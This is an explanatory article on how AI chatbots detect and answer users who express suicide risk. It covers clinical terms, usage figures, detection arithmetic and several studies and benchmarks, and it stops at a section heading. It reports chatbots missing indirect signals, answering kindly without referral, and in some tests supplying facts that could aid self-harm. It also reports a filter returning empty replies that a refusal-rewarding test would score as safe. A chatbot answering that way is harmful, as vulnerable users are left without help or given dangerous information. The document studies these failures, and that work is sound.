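# When chatbots miss suicide risk: patient safety and deployment standards for AI used in mental health

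## Suicide risk, chatbots and what counts as a miss

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now in use run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers offer these chatbots mainly for searching, writing and office work, but users also write to them about grief, debt, loneliness and sometimes thoughts of suicide. When someone mentions suicidal thoughts, a chatbot can miss the danger, recognise it but reply badly, or reply kindly without giving the person a way to reach another human being. Health services study comparable failures by doctors and nurses as part of patient safety. Much of that field's vocabulary also applies to chatbots, although most people who confide in them are not patients.

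Suicide is the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29, according to World Health Organization figures that Saltz and Leibowicz cite in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. By some counts, they add, more than half of people with a mental health condition never seek treatment. For some users, then, a chatbot is the only listener available at that moment. (Anyone who is having such thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The Find A Helpline directory lists services in other countries.)

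### How clinicians describe suicide risk

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or the intent to act. Clinicians call ideation passive when a person wishes to be dead but has no thought of ending their life, and active when the person thinks about doing so. A plan adds some idea of how, when or where. Intent is the resolve to act. A person may think about a plan for years without intending to carry it out, or may decide to act tonight without having a plan. Preparatory behaviour and suicide attempts go beyond thoughts, plans and intent. Non-suicidal self-injury, in which people hurt themselves to relieve distress and do not mean to die, is a separate behaviour, though people who do it have a higher risk of suicide later.

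Many clinicians structure their questions with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives different services a common way to describe severity. People can move up and down its grades. As Saltz and Leibowicz point out, they move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation, so an answer from the start of an evening may be out of date by the end of it.

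A clinician also wants to know about access to means, or whether the person could readily get what they would use. Easy access shortens the time between a thought and an act, and a family can often limit it the same day.

Chronic suicide risk is the level a person carries for months or years because of past attempts, long illness or other lasting circumstances. Acute risk is risk that has risen in the last hours or days. A man who attempted suicide ten years ago and is now well has a raised chronic risk and perhaps a low acute one. A woman with no psychiatric history who lost her job on Monday and had formed a plan by Thursday has a low chronic risk and a raised acute one. The distinction matters for chatbots because much of the evidence for chronic risk lies in a person's history. Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of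 Suicide Risk* (2025), took seven key risk factors from a large meta-analysis: previous psychiatric hospitalisation, a previous attempt, previous ideation, previous self-injury, stressful life events, hopelessness and a diagnosis of depression. Most of these would appear in a medical record, but a chatbot usually has no record and knows only what the user has typed. Even a clinician with the full record cannot predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide.

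Some users state suicidal thoughts outright, while others talk about being a burden or no longer belonging anywhere. The influential interpersonal theory of suicide holds that these two beliefs together can produce the desire to die. A chatbot that checks only for the word "suicide" will miss these indirect statements.

### What a clinician does next

The usual first step is to ask, in plain words, whether the person is thinking about suicide. Judd and colleagues review research showing that asking in clinical settings does not induce suicidal ideation and may reduce it, although many people fear that the question will plant the idea. They also cite a review of nearly fifty years of prevention research, which found that interventions that addressed suicide openly did consistently better than those that avoided it.

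If the answer is yes, the next questions are whether the person has a plan, how strong their intent is, what means they have within reach, whether anyone is with them and what has changed lately. The answers separate someone who needs emergency care now from someone who needs an appointment this week. Sending the police or an ambulance is the most extreme response, and it is contested. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that such interventions can go badly, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and some people avoid helplines because they fear a call will end in involuntary hospitalisation.

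When a patient can stay safe for the moment, the clinician and patient write a safety plan together. It lists the patient's warning signs, things that help them cope, people they can turn to and emergency contacts. It also covers limiting access to means of suicide, for instance by asking a relative to store a firearm elsewhere until the crisis has passed. Saltz and Leibowicz insist that telling someone to call a helpline is not a safety plan.

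The last step is to connect the person with help. In a warm handoff, the clinician introduces the patient directly to the next service or stays on the line until someone picks up. Research has found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals among adolescents with depression and anxiety.

Nobody expects all of this from a bystander. Helplines and community trainers teach laypeople a shorter routine called Question, Persuade, Refer, in which they ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and send them to the right place. One participant in Saltz and Leibowicz's consultation wondered whether a chatbot might do the work of such a trained layperson, without pretending to be a crisis service. Much of the disagreement over what chatbots should do for their users comes from comparing them with different things. Nearly any reply falls short of a psychiatrist's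 standard, but a reply with a crisis number almost always meets the standard of a search engine, which has shown such a number for more than a decade.

### Four kinds of chatbot

The right comparison also depends on what the maker has promised. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not built as mental-health products, but their makers promise help with almost any task, including emotional support. The companies do not disown this use. OpenAI promised support for people in distress, though not treatment, when it wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling" and can guide them towards friends, family or a professional.

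Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, offer an ongoing personal relationship. A user may return to the same character every night and tell it things they tell no one else. This gives the chatbot more chances to detect a change in the user. It also gives the maker a commercial interest in keeping the conversation going, which can conflict with referring the user to someone else.

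Purpose-built chatbots, such as Wysa and Noah AI, are designed to offer mental-health support, usually without a clinician present. Someone who downloads one has reason to assume that its designers thought about suicidal users. Patients using a clinical chatbot also have reason to assume that someone is accountable for what happens, because it is part of care for which a clinician or health service is responsible. A clinic might use one to collect a patient's history before a first appointment, or to keep in touch between sessions. A patient may not know whether anyone reads the conversation overnight.

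These categories describe what companies offer, but people don't always use the products that way. Saltz and Leibowicz call general-purpose chatbots the default AI therapists for many people in crisis, because so many people already have one. The categories also don't describe the underlying technology. A company can build a companion on another company's model through a developer interface (API), which gives direct access to the model but may not include the safeguards in the original company's own app.

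### How many people

OpenAI published the best-known figures in an October 2025 post. It estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025), so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week.

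The first percentage is a share of users and counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, the more serious end of the range, so the 1.2 million excludes people with ideation but no plan or intent. The second is a share of messages and also counts implicit signs and ideation, so neither percentage can be calculated from the other. Multiplying the weekly number of users by 52 does not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

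When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more people without it than with it. Suppose that OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were not at risk. With 800 million users, that error alone would add roughly 800,000 people to the count. Any at-risk users the system missed would make the count too low. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimate and warned that the figure might change materially as its methods improved. The estimate is good evidence that the number of people is very large, but weak evidence that it is 1.2 million rather than, say, 600,000 or two million.

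Some news coverage misread another number. ABC7 Bay Area reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional resources 9% of the time. The 9% comes from a test in which OpenAI's newest model gave the desired reply in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were difficult, and said the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published in May 2026, called these cases uncommon but gave no new rate. The number of users has grown. If the 0.15% rate still held, one billion weekly users would mean 1.5 million people a week, and the 1.2 billion that a ChatGPT product lead claimed in November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, would mean 1.8 million. Both figures are extrapolations from a rate more than a year old, and ChatGPT's models and users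 have changed since.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Among adults under 30 in the same survey, it was one in five (Pew Research Center, 2026, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). At about the same time, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) asked a broader question, about using AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year, and 16% of adults and 28% of those under 30 said they had. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to have used AI this way (30% against 14%).

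Young people's use of chatbots for mental-health advice is rising quickly. Researchers from RAND and Mass General Brigham surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*). They found that 19.2% had used chatbots this way, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026).

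These surveys measured emotional support and mental-health advice in general, so they can't be used to check OpenAI's estimate about suicide. *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (KPRC Click2Houston, 2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of the young users in the RAND study had told no one they were using a chatbot for this kind of help. Of the adults in KFF's poll who had used AI for mental health, 42% later followed up with a mental-health professional, though that result is based on 234 people and has a margin of error of eight points. Many users therefore have no one else to notice what the chatbot misses. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who had kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend.

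### Three failures in one conversation

In an invented case, Dana, who lives in Leeds, is talking to a general-purpose chatbot late in the evening. She has mentioned that she lost her job in the spring and her sister's family would be less worn out without her. Now she asks for help writing an advertisement to rehome her dog soon, because she won't be around to look after him. The chatbot writes a warm advertisement and suggests a better photograph.

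This is a **missed signal**, a failure to recognise suicide risk that the user's words expressed or implied. The request is harmless by itself, since people rehome dogs when they emigrate, but it suggests risk when combined with what Dana said earlier. OpenAI's post of May 2026 describes the same difficulty, that an ordinary request can mean something quite different after signs of distress. The chatbot did not need to be certain before asking what she meant by not being around, and whether she was thinking about suicide. If she was only taking a job in Canada, the question would have been briefly awkward. Under this definition, if Dana had mentioned only the dog, and said nothing about leaving or about her sister, her words would have contained no signal to miss, whatever she was feeling.

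Dana then writes that she has been thinking about ending her life. The chatbot replies that it is sorry she is in so much pain, and offers some tips for better sleep. This is an **inadequate response**: a reply that recognises risk but omits a needed step or adds something harmful. Clinicians have tried to define the needed steps, and the codebook that Judd and colleagues used lists five: name the danger directly, show empathy or concern, encourage the person to reach out to others, give a specific resource such as a helpline, and invite them to keep talking about it. Dana's chatbot only showed empathy. A reply could complete all five steps without asking whether she has a plan or is safe tonight, so the list is a minimum, well below what a clinician would do. A reply can also be inadequate because of what it adds. If the chatbot had told Dana that she was wise to keep this from her sister,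 its sympathy would not have made up for that.

People who score such replies do not always agree. Judd and colleagues re-analysed ratings from an earlier study with the same codebook and measured agreement using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a reply gave a specific resource and 0.64 for whether it recognised the risk directly. It is harder to judge whether a reply has really acknowledged the danger than whether it includes a phone number, and that difficulty affects any published failure rate.

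Finally, Dana asks who she could talk to tonight. The chatbot gives her 988, the North American helpline number. When she says it doesn't work from Leeds, the chatbot advises her to find a therapist. This is a **failed handoff**, a case where the user needed human help and got no usable route to it. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refer people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, which would have avoided this failure. But even the right number may not be a usable route. If Dana had said she would never ring a helpline, repeating the number would not have connected her with anyone, but helping her word a message to her sister might have.

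A chatbot can fail in one of these three ways without failing in the others. Many products show a crisis banner, a notice with helpline details beside or above the model's reply, which can give a user a route to help even when the reply misses the signal. A chatbot can also respond perceptively and kindly for an hour without ever directing the user to another person.

### Terms from patient safety

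Two more terms from patient safety help describe what happened to Dana. A hazard is anything that could injure someone. If a product shows an American helpline number to users everywhere, that number is a hazard even before anyone in Leeds sees it. Harm is the injury itself, which here includes death, physical injury, worsened distress and delayed care. Dana's chatbot failed her three times, but we can't tell from that whether she came to harm or, if she did, whether the chatbot caused it.

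Suppose Dana's sister happens to call, hears something in her voice and drives over. The evening becomes a near miss, a failure that could have led to harm but did not, whether by luck or because someone else stepped in. Hospitals collect reports of near misses because they expose the same weaknesses as injuries do, without anyone being hurt. This is harder for a chatbot company, which has the transcript but won't learn about the call unless Dana comes back and mentions it.

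An error of omission is a failure to do something that was needed, such as asking Dana about suicide. An error of commission is doing something harmful, such as advising her to keep it from her sister. Errors of commission are easier to see in a transcript, and a company can reduce them by having its chatbot say less, but saying less is also dangerous. In the experiment by Judd and colleagues, clinicians played clients who disclosed one risk factor after another to an open-source model, OLMo-2-32b. As the disclosures mounted, the model became less likely to invite further conversation. Judd and colleagues count this withdrawal as a hazard, alongside replies that reinforce delusions or assist a suicidal act, because a person who has just disclosed something painful may feel dismissed and stop looking for help. A filter that ends the conversation at the first mention of suicide would prevent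 nearly every error of commission in Dana's case, but it would also leave her alone at midnight with only a phone number to call.

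## How chatbots detect suicide risk and why they miss it

When Dana asked the chatbot to help rehome her dog, up to two programs could have detected signs of suicide risk in what else she had told it. One was the language model that wrote the advertisement. A model uses the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, so its input included Dana's remark about her sister. Some products also run a classifier, a separate program that scores users' messages for signs of suicide risk. Developers train the model and the classifier differently, and the two programs miss different signs.

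### Training the model and the classifier

Before a model becomes a chatbot, it learns from a huge amount of general text, including novels, news reports and forum posts in which people describe despair. It picks up many of the ways people talk about suicide without anyone teaching it to detect risk. How it answers such talk depends on later training, in which developers show it the replies they want. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe the features of a sensitive conversation and good and bad ways to respond. Clinicians write ideal replies and rate the model's attempts.

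Experts don't fully agree on what the model should learn. When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The model may also never explicitly classify the user as at risk or not, because its task is to write a reply. An outsider who sees a poor reply often can't tell whether the model failed to detect the danger or detected it and answered badly.

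To build a classifier that detects suicide risk, developers typically collect messages, ask people to label the ones that express risk, and train the program to reproduce those labels. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier in Ash, a purpose-built chatbot from the New York company Slingshot AI. A fast program first converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags anything that might indicate suicidal thoughts or self-injury. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and removes false alarms. Slingshot trained the classifier on real use of the app because developers who invent examples tend to write more plainly than people in distress do.

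Ash's classifier has no access to the conversational model's replies or internal workings. If the classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a crisis banner whatever the model has written, which helps when the model makes a mistake. But the classifier scores messages with little context, so it can miss risks that are only clear from earlier messages. One Ash user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for thoughts of self-harm and their urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react because the messages contained nothing explicit. The conversational model connected the code with the earlier explanation and gave crisis resources.

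### Risk inside an ordinary request

Dana's advertisement is a hard case for both kinds of software because nothing in the request is about suicide. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of this problem. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten short messages, two for each of five symptoms, including suicidal ideation. In one message, the user mentioned a recent setback and then asked a factual question. The question would be innocent from most people, but the answer could help someone who meant to end their life. A reply passed if it did not supply the facts.

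The general-purpose models, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama, responded appropriately to the suicidal-ideation messages about 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, but their figure covers all five symptoms, so the two are not directly comparable. Five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy or emotional support responded appropriately only about 50% of the time across the ten messages. Two of them, Noni from the therapy platform 7 Cups and a "Therapist" character on Character.ai, answered the hidden-risk question with the facts it requested.

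GPT-4o's replies to that question show two kinds of failure. One reply sympathised about the setback and then answered as if the user were a visitor planning a day out, which is a missed signal. Another urged the user to consider contacting a mental-health professional but still supplied the facts. That is better described as an inadequate response, because the model had evidently detected some danger.

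Moore and colleagues gave the general-purpose models written instructions drawn from clinical guidelines, which improved their scores considerably, so the same models would probably have done worse without them. But two messages per symptom is a very small test, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The pass mark was also crude. A chatbot that refused the question for an unrelated reason would have passed without detecting that the user might be suicidal, and one that asked the user about suicide but also supplied the facts would have failed. Moore and colleagues did not intend the test as a benchmark. It is good evidence that the failure occurred in products people were using, but it doesn't measure how often.

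### Recognising a crisis and still answering badly

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of messages. They merged 12 public datasets of counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations into about 239,000 user inputs, and drew 2,046 at random as a test set. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the test inputs as "no crisis" or as one of six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems, and dangerous behaviour. The model produced no final label for two inputs. Of the other 2,044, it labelled 380 as suicidal ideation, 139 as self-harm and 1,231 as no crisis.

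The researchers then sent each input to five models three times and collected 30,660 replies. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) against criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience helped write. Average scores were high for all five models, but the share of harmful replies varied widely.

| Model | Harmful replies, all inputs | Harmful replies, self-harm inputs |
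|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.26% | under 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look reassuring partly because three-fifths of the inputs contained no crisis. For suicidal ideation, the share of harmful responses ranged from 0.35% with GPT-5-nano to 6.40% with Grok 4 Fast. The models were built at about the same time, so this spread suggests that much of the problem comes from how companies train and restrain their models, and that some companies had already greatly reduced it.

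All five models did well with explicit statements of distress and worse with indirect ones, especially requests for information that a person could use to hurt themselves. They tended to answer these requests neutrally and accurately, without asking why the person wanted to know. But Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that models could label such messages as signs of a crisis when asked to. A model that can detect risk may therefore still fail to do so when the user has asked for something else. Requests for help with suicide-related writing raise the same difficulty.

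One limitation of these figures is that GPT-4o-mini labelled the inputs, judged the replies and was one of the five models tested. Its scores were within one point of a human rater's 84% of the time, while two human raters' scores were that close 95% of the time. If it wrongly labelled an indirect message "no crisis", it then judged replies to that message by the wrong criteria, so the published rates could understate how often models miss indirect signs of suicide risk, the failure that matters most here. The study also gave the models each input through a developer interface, without any earlier conversation or the safeguards in a company's own app. It did not test how models respond when someone discloses risk gradually over many messages.

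### Ambiguity and denial

Some messages are hard for anyone to classify. Four experts labelled 206 inputs for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, with only moderate agreement (kappa 0.55). Most of the confusion concerned anxiety. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. The experts rarely confused suicidal ideation with anything else, which suggests that people can usually agree when a message expresses suicidal thoughts.

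Judging how serious those thoughts are is harder. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies and concluded that chatbots assess very low and very high risk reasonably well but consistently fail to distinguish the levels in between. In one of the studies, Lauderdale and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini rate the risk of simulated military veterans. Compared with clinicians, the chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. Their treatment plans followed the veterans' chronic risk rather than their acute risk, and GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran. A chatbot that plans treatment around chronic risk could treat someone who attempted suicide ten years ago as an emergency and offer little help to someone who made a plan this week.

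Users may also deny suicidal thoughts when asked. Denial is sometimes deliberate, from shame or fear of the consequences, but the wording of a question also affects the answer. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people answered no when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. In follow-up questions, about 14% of them said they had at some point thought they should, or maybe should, end their lives. Another 38% reported passive thoughts, such as wishing to be dead or to disappear. The sample was unusual, since nearly four-fifths of all participants had answered yes to the opening question, so the percentages won't apply to chatbot users. They do suggest that a chatbot should not treat a single no as conclusive, particularly when the rest of the conversation indicates suicidal thoughts.

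### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a detector that handles indirect language well has to find a small number of messages that show suicide risk among a far larger number that don't. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, or 500 in every million.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It catches 475 of the 500 at-risk messages and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,500 others, which is 9,995 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is the number of correct flags divided by all flags:

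475 ÷ (475 + 9,995) ≈ 4.5%

The detector classifies 99% of all messages correctly, but more than 95% of its flags are false. Improving its specificity would lower that share far more than improving its sensitivity, because even perfect sensitivity would add only 25 correct flags.

| Specificity | At-risk messages caught | At-risk messages missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
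| 99% | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 475 | 25 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| 99.99% | 475 | 25 | about 100 | 83% |

Most detectors give each message a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which a message is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more at-risk messages. Indirect messages are likely to be missed first, because they score lowest. In a footnote to its prevalence estimates, OpenAI described this trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), writing that to get useful recall, "we have to tolerate some false positives".

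A two-step classifier like Ash's eases the trade-off. If the first step catches 98% of at-risk messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it passes on 490 at-risk messages and about 50,000 others. If the second step then keeps 97% of the at-risk messages and dismisses 99% of the others, 475 correct flags remain against about 500 false ones, and the positive predictive value rises to 49%. The second step, which costs more to run, checks only about 50,000 messages instead of a million. Real systems will do less well than these invented figures suggest, because the harmless messages that the first step wrongly flags are also the ones the second is most likely to flag. The second step also cannot catch at-risk messages that the first step missed, because it never receives them.

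The 25 missed messages don't necessarily mean 25 missed people. The detector has several chances to identify someone who writes about suicide several times in an evening, although it may miss every message from someone who writes indirectly. False alarms also accumulate. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of triggering a flag, a user who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

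The harm from false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. Thousands of unnecessary police visits would do far more harm than thousands of unnecessary helpline notices, which are a nuisance and may teach people to ignore such notices.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Most tests of detection use messages that researchers wrote or collected elsewhere. The Ash audit, which Stamatis and colleagues report in the same paper, used conversations from the product itself. Slingshot AI ran the audit, employs four of the six authors, and helped fund the research of a fifth.

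The team randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury. If the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it. In September, one flag in the four runs was enough for a review. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the team required three flags.

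The judge flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which the classifier had already caught. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80, which were the classifier's known misses. In 77 of these, the conversational model had given crisis resources on its own, which strongly supports having both layers. In the other three, all about self-injury, neither layer provided crisis resources.

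The paper counts all three conversations as false negatives, although in two of them the model had plainly detected that something was wrong. In one of those two, it persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the other, it calmed the user down without offering any resources, and the user later left positive feedback saying the urge had passed. The third conversation ended with an ambiguous abbreviation.

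Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 include 264 conversations in which psychologists found no risk. Without those, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%, if all 456 conversations the classifier caught involved genuine risk, which nobody checked. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the rate is 3 in 80, or almost 4%. All these rates are low, but they count only conversations that the judge flagged. For this reason, Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, calls the reported misses a lower bound in *Chatbot Safety*, but he still found the results reassuring.

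To look for cases the judge might have missed, psychologists reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, and the model had given crisis resources in each. The paper's estimate from this sample is that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean that Ash failed in about half of the conversations that did. The true rate is probably far lower, but six cases are too few to show it. The paper's confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

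Detecting risk is easier for a purpose-built chatbot than for a general-purpose one because more of its users come to talk about their distress. In the random sample, the judge wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 conversations without risk, a specificity of 99.2%, and 6 of its 11 flags were correct. Signs of risk are about 20 times rarer among ChatGPT messages. If a detector with the same specificity caught every case there, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

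### Detecting expressed risk is not predicting suicide

All of these detectors look for something already in the conversation. Predicting who will later attempt or die by suicide is a separate task, and psychiatry has long tried to do it with mostly discouraging results.

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from fifty years of research. Individual risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the period. This result does not directly measure clinicians' judgement because, as the 2026 review *Suicide risk assessment* notes, they don't rely on one factor at a time. Statistical models that combine many factors do better, but they still produce many false alarms because suicide is rare. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski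 and colleagues, 2019) examined 64 such models, covering more than 14 million people. Most had good overall accuracy, yet in most of them no more than 1% of the people flagged died by suicide.

In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a health-record model scored mental-health visits for suicide risk. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths, but only 0.26% of the patients in that group, or about one in 385, died by suicide within 90 days.

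What people tell a clinician is also a limited guide to their suicide risk. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies of people whom clinicians or researchers had assessed for suicidal thoughts. About 60% of those who later died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts at the assessment. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was 78%. Some must have concealed their thoughts, while others may not have had any yet, since follow-up often lasted years. Results varied greatly between studies. In the studies that followed whole groups over time, 1.7% of the people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide, over an average of nine years.

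If those findings carry over to chatbots, many people who later die by suicide will have typed nothing a detector could catch. Most people whose messages do show signs of risk will not die by suicide, but they are in distress and need a good reply. So it would be a mistake to judge a detector by how well it predicts deaths, or to excuse a missed signal because suicide is unpredictable.

British guidance has moved away from prediction for similar reasons. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets clinical guidelines in England, advised in 2022 against using risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* recommends that assessment focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*,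 a summary for family doctors, reports that later NHS England guidance calls sorting patients into fixed levels of risk "unacceptable". Of the patients in contact with mental health services who died by suicide, clinicians had judged 80% to be at low risk at their last encounter. A chatbot that scored users as low, medium or high risk and offered help only to the highest group would repeat a practice that health services are abandoning.

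Some researchers think prediction can be useful. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, identified five models that performed well on new groups of patients, among many that nobody had properly tested. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* argues that a low positive predictive value is unavoidable for any rare outcome, and that the lowest acceptable value depends on the cost of acting on a flag. It cites an American economic analysis of a low-cost intervention, a safety plan with follow-up phone calls. At a specificity of 95%, the intervention would be worth its cost even if only 0.07% of the flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide.

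The same reasoning supports a sensitive detector in a chatbot, provided that a flag leads to something mild, such as a question about suicide. The question takes the user a few seconds, and evidence from clinical settings indicates that asking does not give people the idea. But if a chatbot company sent the police to everyone in a group like the top 5% in the health-record study, officers would visit about 384 people who were not going to die by suicide in the next three months for each one who was.

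## What chatbots do once risk has been expressed

Dana stated her risk explicitly when she wrote that she had been thinking about ending her life, and leading chatbots now answer a message that plain with a referral nearly every time. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, each opening with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them, almost always a specific service such as a crisis line, but only 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. Chatbots differ much more in the rest of the reply than in whether they give a referral.

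### The parts of an adequate reply

Judd and colleagues used a codebook that covers whether a chatbot recognizes the risk, responds with compassion and directs the user to other people. A fuller standard also covers whether it asks directly about the risk, tries to de-escalate and avoids saying anything harmful.

In Dana's case, an adequate reply would name suicide plainly, because a vague line about hard times would leave her unsure whether the chatbot had understood. It would ask whether she means to act on the thought tonight and whether she is alone, and it would be kind enough that she wants to keep answering. De-escalation means a concrete step that lowers the distress or delays any action, such as sitting with a neighbour for an hour or putting off every decision until morning. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, say a responsible reply makes the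 user more ready to take a positive step and less ready to take a harmful one. The reply would also give Dana a service she can reach from Leeds at midnight, and it would contain nothing that could shame her, confirm her belief that her family would be better off without her, or help her hurt herself.

A refusal meets only the last of these requirements. It would leave Dana without help, yet a test for harmful content would pass it.

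In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of test runs, apparently because of a filter somewhere between the model and the researchers. This happened in 34% of the runs that portrayed an escalating crisis, but in under 1% of those about suicidal thoughts or suicide planning. The filter seems to have reacted more to agitation and anger than to danger. A test that rewards refusal would have scored all of these empty replies as safe. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter was run by Anthropic or by the service that connected them to the model, and Anthropic's own app may behave differently. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned empty replies in 1.7% of runs.

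### How DistressBench scores a reply

Rein and colleagues at the company Scale AI built DistressBench to measure what a reply provides as well as what it avoids. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, on subjects from loneliness and grief to the aftermath of an attempt. The user sends a single message in 299 of the conversations and several, nearly always three, in the other 419.

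Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply gives the 988 number. A language model drafted most of the lists from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded almost nine in ten of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 more and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it met as a share of the total weight:

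score = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and ℓ is 1 if the reply met it and 0 if not. Three LLM judges vote on each criterion. Their verdicts matched the clinicians' at least as closely as the clinicians' verdicts matched one another. When the user sends several messages, the judges score only the chatbot's last reply. Each of 25 models went through all 718 conversations three times, and its overall score is the average.

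A made-up list for Dana shows how the sum works. In this example, the chatbot recognises the danger and responds warmly, but offers no helpline or suggestion for getting through the night.

| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that she may be suicidal | 20 | Yes |
| Gives a helpline that works in Britain | 18 | No |
| Suggests a step for getting through the night | 15 | No |
| Contains nothing harmful | 15 | Yes |
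| Responds with compassion | 10 | Yes |
| Does not shame or lecture her | 8 | Yes |
| Explains that it is not a clinician | 4 | No |

The reply earns 53 of 90 points, or 59%, although it leaves Dana with nothing to do next.

### What the 25 models did

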